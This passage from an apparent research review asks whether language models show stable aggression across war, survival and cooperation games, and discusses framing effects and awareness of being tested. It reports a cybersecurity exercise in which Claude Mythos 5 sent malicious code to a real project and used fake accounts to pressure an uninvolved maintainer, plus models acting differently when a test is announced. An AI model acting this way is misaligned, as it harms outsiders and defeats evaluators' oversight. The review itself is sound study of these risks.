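|---|---|---|
| All 82 models | 4.3% | 68.8% |
| Mistral | 0% | 100% |
| Claude | 0% | 71.4% |
| GPT | 8.9% | 71.1% |
| Gemini | 0% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek | 25.0% | 35.0% |

The Claude models gave no usable answer in a quarter or more of the trials, but all 210 of their usable answers to the first version were A, and all 200 to the second were B.

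The two versions differ slightly. The second doesn't cover an exact tie, and it leaves the reader to work out that A is always safe. The models could reply only with a single letter, so those without hidden reasoning couldn't work this out in writing. Some of the difference may therefore reflect a failure to notice the safe option, rather than a greater willingness to take a risk for others. Wang and Zhang also used a setting that makes repeated answers nearly the same, so the 1,640 replies to each version are closer to 82 independent observations. Even so, a 64.5-point gap across so many models is far too large to be chance.

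The effect also appears in ordinary two-player games. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that models cooperate 30.7 percentage points more often when the story is about sharing with friends than when it is about business, with the payoffs unchanged. The estimate covers three models and four games. It was recalculated from rates in earlier publications and deliberately reduced to be cautious.

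Cooperation can change even when the story stays the same. Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same number doesn't change the equilibrium, because the payoffs keep the same proportions. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), this kind of change moved cooperation by as much as 63.6 points, raising it in some models and lowering it in others. Expectations about friends or bankers can't easily explain that. A researcher who chooses payoffs of 0.5 and 0.3 instead of 5 and 3 may reach a different conclusion about how cooperative a model is.

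Not every rewording has a large effect. *Corrupted by Reasoning*, a 2025 study of a game with a shared pot, tested a version that described players as community members investing in a local project. Llama 3.3 70B stayed highly cooperative, and OpenAI's o1-mini contributed somewhat more but still tended to keep its money. The study ran the new wording only once, compared with five times for the original, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

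### Why a sensitive model can still have a disposition

Suppose one model attacks in 80 percent of games framed as a war and 50 percent of the same games framed neutrally, while a second model attacks in 40 and 10 percent. The wording affects both models, but it does not explain why the first attacks 40 percentage points more often under each framing. Sensitivity to wording therefore does not by itself rule out a disposition towards aggression. The evidence for such a disposition is weaker if changing the wording closes the gap or reverses the models' order.

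In Chupilkin's experiment, at least one model changed rank when a sentence announcing a test was added to the prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was more willing than average to start a war under the ordinary prompt and far less willing than average with the added sentence. A ranking based only on the announced test would have put it near the peaceful end.

*GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows a more stable pattern across 490 different stories with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. In one, two rival states decide whether to limit autonomous weapons. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 chose the cooperative action in 98 percent of cases and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast in 2 percent, so neither model's choice can have changed often between stories. GPT-5.1 cooperated in 44 percent of cases, which could mean that it reacted to differences between the stories or that it chose inconsistently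 within each one.

These 490 stories were more alike than their number suggests, because GPT-5.1 wrote all of them from a common template and they all concern serious dangers from AI. Claude may generally tend to cooperate, or it may have learned to choose the cautious option whenever a question looks like a safety dilemma. Cobben and colleagues found almost no mention of being tested in the models' written reasoning, but a model could respond to the safety theme without thinking about a test.

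### From a game to a real target

A model might attack in a game because nobody will get hurt. If so, telling it that the target is real should make it stop. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had reason to check this after an incident in July 2026.

During a cybersecurity exercise, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, who had nothing to do with the exercise. The model described this person as a simulated character. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of 43 runs in which the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people or organisations.

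In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident without internet access for the institute. They took the model's summary of its progress from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person. They then let the model continue with simulated responses.

The extra information did not lower the attack rate. Even with all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued its attack in every run. Yet when the researchers asked it about the situation separately, it needed only about four additions to answer, more than half the time, that an attack would do harm and was outside the exercise. The model's answers about a target therefore poorly predicted whether it would attack.

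An explicit order reduced attacks much more than evidence that somebody would get hurt. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in three of 25 runs. Its weaker response to the evidence is almost the reverse of the problem in the framing studies, where models changed their choices in response to details that should have made no difference.

The replay has its own weaknesses. It was still a simulation, and the model may have suspected this regardless of what the summary contained. It also started after the model had committed to a plan, which might be harder to abandon than to reject at the outset. And it was not a survival game. Mythos 5 had no rivals and was trying to complete an assigned task, so its conduct can't show that a model that attacks other players on a grid would attack real people. But its conduct does undermine the assumption that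 a model will hold back once it has good evidence that the target is real.

The label can also be wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems after being told they were in a simulation with no internet access. A configuration error had connected them to the internet, but Anthropic found that the models also tended to disregard or misread evidence that the systems were real.

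Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model states that its surroundings are simulated. That seems right for the cybersecurity exercises, where the attacks broke the limits of the assigned task. An attack is weaker evidence in a game whose rules permit or reward attacks.

Good behaviour in a test is also hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 other simulated exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3 percent. But Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 percent of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. Training may have made the newer models safer, or they may have become better at recognising a test. Chupilkin's results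 show how much announcing a test can change a model's answers.

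## Whether the same models are aggressive in every game

A generally aggressive model should fight more than other models in many different games, and under different wordings of the same game. Nobody has run one set of models through all the games described so far, so this comparison draws on separate experiments. In the table, "betrayal required" means that a player can't win without breaking a promise.

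| Game | What fighting costs | How many can win | Betrayal required | Horizon | Messages | Human baseline | Runs | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or refrain | The rest of the game | All do well if peace lasts | No | Unknown, or ten periods | In one of four versions | Similar games only | 320 | War in 72% of games |
| Nuclear crisis | Wear on both sides' forces | One | No | 40 turns, or a deadline of 12 to 20 | Announced intentions | None | 21 | Action at 450 or above in 95% of games |
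| Energy grid without food | Nothing | None for long, but a killer lasts longer | No | Not stated | Yes | None | Probably 6 per model and prompt | Attacks in 0 to 83% of trials |
| Simulated towns | Possible retaliation | All can survive | No | 15 days | Yes | None | One published run per town | 0 to 683 crimes |
| Agent Island | Possibly a juror's vote | One | No, but alliances must end | Five votes and a final | Private talks and public pitches | None sound | 999 | GPT-5.5 won 45% of its games; betrayals uncounted |
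| So Long Sucker | Chips and an ally's help | One | Unproven, but alliances must end | Until one player is left | In some games | People played, but nobody counted promises | 146 between models, 605 with a person | Gemini won 9 to 90%, depending on length and talking |
| Diplomacy | Risk of counterattack | Several by the rules, one by the prompt | No | Until 1925 | Three rounds before each move | Broken friendships only | 8 per model for promises | Models broke 35 to 51% of promises |
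| Bidding for capacity | The bid | All get a share | No | One round, or ten | None | Tullock contests | 3 shown for the cooperative prompt | Equilibrium bids in the one-round version |
| Colonel Blotto | Nothing, as unused units are worthless | One per match | No | One round | None | Same game | 207 entries each from people and models | Models scored 26% fewer points |

Colonel Blotto is the only game that allows a direct comparison between people and models, but it doesn't measure how willing either is to fight. For the most violent games, nobody knows how often people would attack under the same rules.

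### What the most violent games share

Models attacked at the highest rates in the attack game with a stated length, the nuclear crises and the energy grid. In all three, a successful attack benefits the attacker at once and can leave the victim unable to retaliate. The first attack ends the attack game, a player killed on the grid is out of the game, and a large enough lead wins a nuclear crisis outright. Players also had reason to fear that the other side would strike first, and they had no way to make a binding peace.

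*Age of LLM* (2026) describes another game with these features, played by 15 models over 54 matches. Two models fight with incomplete information and can launch nuclear weapons secretly and at the same time. Rushing to nuclear weapons dominated, with a 78 percent share in the matches played under consistent rules. Typically one side launched a single weapon and the other launched none. The study attributes this largely to the rules rather than to a failure to understand deterrence. The prompt also encouraged players to seek victory, and peace meant a draw, which players accepted only once.

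Models fought often in the attack game even though both players could do well by keeping the peace, so frequent fighting doesn't require a game with a single winner. The consequences of losing seem to matter more, as they did for people in McBride and Skaperdas's experiment.

These features help explain why a game produces many attacks, but not why models behave differently in the same game. They also do little to explain the towns, where a punch could not remove a rival, victims could hit back, and all ten agents could survive, yet Gemini's agents committed 683 crimes. Of the high-conflict cases, this one is the hardest to attribute to the rules, although the prompt did suggest punching as a way to restore Influence.

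### Following the models from game to game

The most useful comparisons involve models that appear under the same name in several studies. Four of them have mixed records.

| Model | More peaceful results | More hostile results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No attacks on the energy grid | Action at 450 or above in 86% of its nuclear crises |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2 crimes in its own town | War in 75% of basic attack games; 6% cooperation in repeated games |
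| GPT-5.2 | Average action of 78 in open-ended nuclear crises | Action at 450 or above in all eight crises with a deadline |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Talk of fair turns with copies of itself in So Long Sucker; 84% cooperation after a partner cooperated | 683 crimes in its own town; action at 450 or above in 79% of its nuclear crises |

#### Claude

Claude models were peaceful on the energy grid, in the attack game when its length was unknown, and in their own town. In the energy-grid study, *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku also gave energy away in 83 percent of trials, although this shortened its own life.

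But Sonnet attacked in every game with a stated length of ten periods, and Sonnet 4 escalated in most of its nuclear crises, with or without a deadline. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also made dozens of attacks per game on Pasichnyk's grid.

One possible explanation is that Claude models hold back when peace can last, but fight when only one player can win or when lasting peace is impossible because players know when the game will end. This fits most of the results, but not Pasichnyk's grid, where players could have left each other alone. It was also chosen after the results were known, so it needs testing on new games.

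#### GPT-5 Mini

GPT-5 Mini may have behaved differently in the two games because they rewarded different things. The attack game's prompt ranked attacking a peaceful opponent as the best outcome, while the town banned crime, which usually gained an agent little. A model that simply chose the most rewarding action could therefore fight in the first game and keep the peace in the second. However, such a model should also have recharged its energy, and GPT-5 Mini's agents died because they didn't.

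The agents' general inactivity may also have helped, and so may communication. GPT-5 Mini went to war far less often when the attack game allowed public messages, and agents in the town could talk to each other throughout.

#### Gemini 3 Flash

Affonso describes Gemini 3 Flash as a grudge-holder because it cooperated only 0.3 percent of the time after an opponent defected. This might help explain its mixed record. Copies of such a model can stay friendly with each other as long as none of them defects, but a single punch in a town can start a lasting feud.

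In So Long Sucker, Gemini used an alliance bank to keep chips that it had promised to return. Retaliation doesn't explain this, but Gemini's behaviour at the end of repeated games might. The Gemini 3 models cooperated for most of a ten-round game and then stopped abruptly. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, cooperated 86.9 percent of the time in the first round, more than 54 percent through the ninth, and never in the tenth. A player that cooperates only while it expects something in return would also have reason to turn on an ally in a game with one winner.

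#### Differences in version and settings

Even results for models with the same name may not be comparable. Chupilkin gives no version number for Sonnet or Gemini, so his Sonnet could differ from the versions in the other studies. The opponents also differed, and so did the setting that controls how random a model's replies are, which was 0.7 on the energy grid and 1.0 in Affonso's games.

The energy-grid paper is also inconsistent about Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its results table gives an attack rate of 50 percent under the standard prompt and zero under the "game" prompt, but its text gives the reverse. If the table is right, calling the scenario a game reduced attacks by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash and did not increase them for any model.

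#### Comparing companies

Google's models fought more than Anthropic's in the attack game, on the energy grid and in the towns. In the nuclear crises, Claude used actions at 450 or above slightly more often, but only Gemini deliberately chose an all-out nuclear attack. The ranking of OpenAI's models varied. GPT-5 fought the most in the attack game and GPT-4o fought the most on the energy grid, while GPT-5.2 was the most restrained in open-ended crises.

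The models' written reasoning shows a similar contrast. Affonso scored each model from −1 to 1 on whether its vocabulary was closer to that of its own company's models (positive) or another company's (negative). Anthropic's models averaged 0.48, while OpenAI's averaged −0.60. This supports treating Claude as a family with a recognisable style, but models with similar vocabulary may still behave differently.

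### Studies that test consistency directly

#### Strategic fingerprints

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Most began with two copies each of ten scripted strategies, one OpenAI model and one Google model. After each of the first four phases, strategies that had scored well gained copies and those that had scored poorly lost them.

They summarised each model's play in a "strategic fingerprint", which gives the probabilities that it cooperates after both players cooperated, after both defected, after the other player exploited it, and after it exploited the other player. Unlike an overall cooperation rate, a fingerprint partly corrects for the opponents' behaviour.

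The table shows the five tournaments with the newer pair, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last two columns show how often each model cooperated after being exploited.

| Tournament | Cooperation, GPT-4o mini | Cooperation, Gemini 2.5 Flash | After exploitation, GPT-4o mini | After exploitation, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of ending each round | 87.6% | 85.2% | 15.5% | 3.4% |
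| The same, with a random player added each phase | 87.3% | 84.4% | 23.4% | 11.0% |
| 25% chance of ending | 87.1% | 76.8% | 18.5% | 1.7% |
| 75% chance of ending | 95.7% | 2.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| 10% chance, mostly language models | 95.7% | 92.5% | 47.3% | 9.1% |

GPT-4o mini was more cooperative and more forgiving than its Google rival in all five of its tournaments. The older OpenAI model was also more cooperative than its Google rival in the other two. If neither company's models tended to cooperate more, one company's models would still be more cooperative in all seven tournaments about one time in 64. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the tournaments shared models and opponents and each ran only once.

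The fingerprints varied more in size than in order. GPT-4o mini's forgiveness after exploitation tripled between the first tournament in the table and the last, and Gemini's overall cooperation ranged from 2.2 to 92.5 percent across tournaments. Payne and Alloui-Cros regard Gemini's range as evidence that it adapts well, since defection is the better strategy when a game will probably end after one round. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating in the tournament where games were likely to be that short, and it died out.

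#### Changes between generations

Affonso's games include the same two models, and GPT-4o mini again cooperated more often, at 50.3 percent compared with 28.5 percent for the other model. Both rates were far below those in most of the tournaments.

The order of the companies then reversed, with GPT-5 Mini cooperating only 6.3 percent of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 56.8 percent. Larger models also cooperated more than smaller ones within a generation. GPT-5.4, which is larger than GPT-5 Mini, cooperated 48.4 percent of the time. Anthropic's two small Haiku models cooperated about 40 percent of the time, compared with 69 to 71.5 percent for its four larger models. A finding about one GPT or Gemini model therefore does not reliably predict how its successor or a smaller version will behave.

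Affonso exaggerates the practical effect by warning that a company upgrading from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 Mini would get a model that "defects 33 times more frequently". GPT-5 Mini defects a little less than twice as often as GPT-4o mini, which already defected about half the time. The factor of 33 is the drop in cooperation from GPT-4o mini to the smaller GPT-5 Nano.

Models that rarely cooperated weren't hostile in every kind of game. Models differed little in how competitively they played auctions and Colonel Blotto. Affonso reports that a model's cooperation rate didn't predict how much it demanded in bargaining, but also describes Anthropic's models as demanding less than OpenAI's newest ones. When Affonso looked for common patterns across all 38 games, the strongest accounted for 24.8 percent of the variation between models and the next for 10.1 percent. A general trait could explain some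 of the differences, but most depend on the game.

#### How much belongs to the model and how much to the game

Published results can be used to estimate how much of the variation comes from the model and how much from the game. The model's share is the squared difference between each model's average and the overall average, multiplied by the number of games that model played, summed across models, and divided by the total squared variation across all games. The same calculation with the average for each version of the game gives the game's share. Any remaining difference between average results comes from models responding differently to the same rule change, and the rest is variation between repeated runs.

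| Source of variation | Attack game, all four versions | Attack game, without the ten-period version | Prisoner's dilemma tournaments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 29% | 44% | 24% |
| Version of the game | 22% | 11% | 36% |
| Different responses to the version | 14% | 4% | 40%, including chance |
| Repeated runs | 35% | 40% | Not measurable |

These figures are calculated from the rates published by Chupilkin and by Payne and Alloui-Cros. The first two shares in the first column add up to 51 percent, which matches Chupilkin's regression. The tournament column compares the two companies and includes both generations of their models.

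The share of the variation in aggression that comes from the model depends on which games the researcher includes, so no single percentage can describe it. Dropping the version where every model went to war raises that share from 29 to 44 percent. In the tournaments, leaving out the one with a 75 percent chance of ending, where the two models moved in opposite directions, lowers the figure from 40 to 18 percent.

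#### Consistency across a wider range of games

*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models and 50 people on 24 games, from single prisoner's dilemmas to games with hidden roles. Every model's behaviour score was lower in the hardest group of games than in the easiest, but the models' ranking changed little. GPT-5.1 came first or joint first at all four levels of difficulty and Mistral Large 3 came last, and the rank correlation between the easiest and hardest levels is about 0.84. These scores measure social skill rather than aggression, so a high-ranking model isn't necessarily peaceful.

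People's actions, reasoning and messages were more consistent with each other than the models' were. Xie and colleagues warn that a model can cooperate while looking, in its reasoning, for a chance to exploit the other player. Measuring only its actions would then make its cooperation look more dependable than it is.

#### Stable preferences outside games

Economists have also tested whether models have stable preferences when there is no opponent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) estimated attitudes to risk from the probabilities that 12 models assigned to possible investment choices. All the models avoided risk, to different degrees, but the estimates changed with the prompt. The models' choices also failed a standard test of consistency, which requires that adding another option not change how someone compares the existing ones.

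Dong and colleagues found that wording had little effect on choices between lotteries, so the evidence on risk is mixed. The studies used different tasks and models, and Buchanan and Foster's method may detect small shifts that don't change the final choice.

Reasoning before answering can make choices more consistent. In Dong and colleagues' study, it reduced the effect of wording by about 80 percent in two-player games with explicit payoffs, but increased it by 21 percent in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other can reject it. Reasoning may help a model identify the payoffs regardless of the story, but it can also lead the model to focus on what the story suggests is fair.

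*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) provides the strongest evidence for stable preferences. It had 20 models choose between tasks and then carry out the ones they chose. Models picked shorter tasks when the work was tedious and avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. More capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. Current models may therefore have more stable dispositions than the small, older models in many of the game studies, though a preference for interesting work is weak evidence of whether a model will attack a rival.

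*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends inferring a preference from behaviour and then testing whether it is stable, and the same caution applies to aggression.

### A stable ranking and a stable rate

A model can be consistently more aggressive than another without having a consistent rate of aggression. Suppose model B's odds of attacking are always four times model A's. (A probability of 80 percent means odds of 4 to 1.)

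| | Long game with free talk | Unknown length, no messages | Known end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A attacks | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| Model B attacks | 17% | 80% | 99% |
| Gap in percentage points | 12 | 30 | 4 |

B is more aggressive than A in every game, so their ranking is stable. But A's attack rate varies from 5 to 95 percent across the games, and A attacks far more often in the game with a known end than B does in the game with free talk. Anyone who tested A in the first game and B in the second would wrongly conclude that A is more aggressive.

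The ranking can hold because the rules push both models in the same direction while a difference between them persists. Chupilkin's four models fit this pattern fairly well, because their order held, apart from ties, even as Sonnet's war rate ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The difference between models might come from training. Teo, for instance, found that Qwen models trained to follow instructions made larger opening contributions in a shared-pot game than versions without that training.

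Differences in disposition are easiest to see when the rules make both peace and war viable. If each model in the example played 20 games of unknown length, A would attack at least as often as B in only about 3 percent of such experiments. If the length were known, this would happen in about 45 percent of them, so the experiment would reveal little about which model was more aggressive. Yao and colleagues also report that behaviour depended heavily on the model when their prompt didn't say how many rounds to consider.

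The ranking of models by aggression doesn't hold when they respond differently to the same rule change. In Payne's nuclear crises, GPT-5.2 was clearly more restrained than Claude only when there was no deadline, although the scenarios with and without deadlines also differed in other ways. Models also respond differently to knowing when a game will end. Teo's Qwen models contributed less when told that the game had a fixed length, but kept contributing in the last round, whereas Gemini 3 Pro cooperated until the last round and then defected.

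If models rank in the same order of aggression across games, that ranking is enough to choose the less aggressive of two models, but predicting how often the chosen model will attack requires knowing its attack rate under the rules, opponents and wording it will face.
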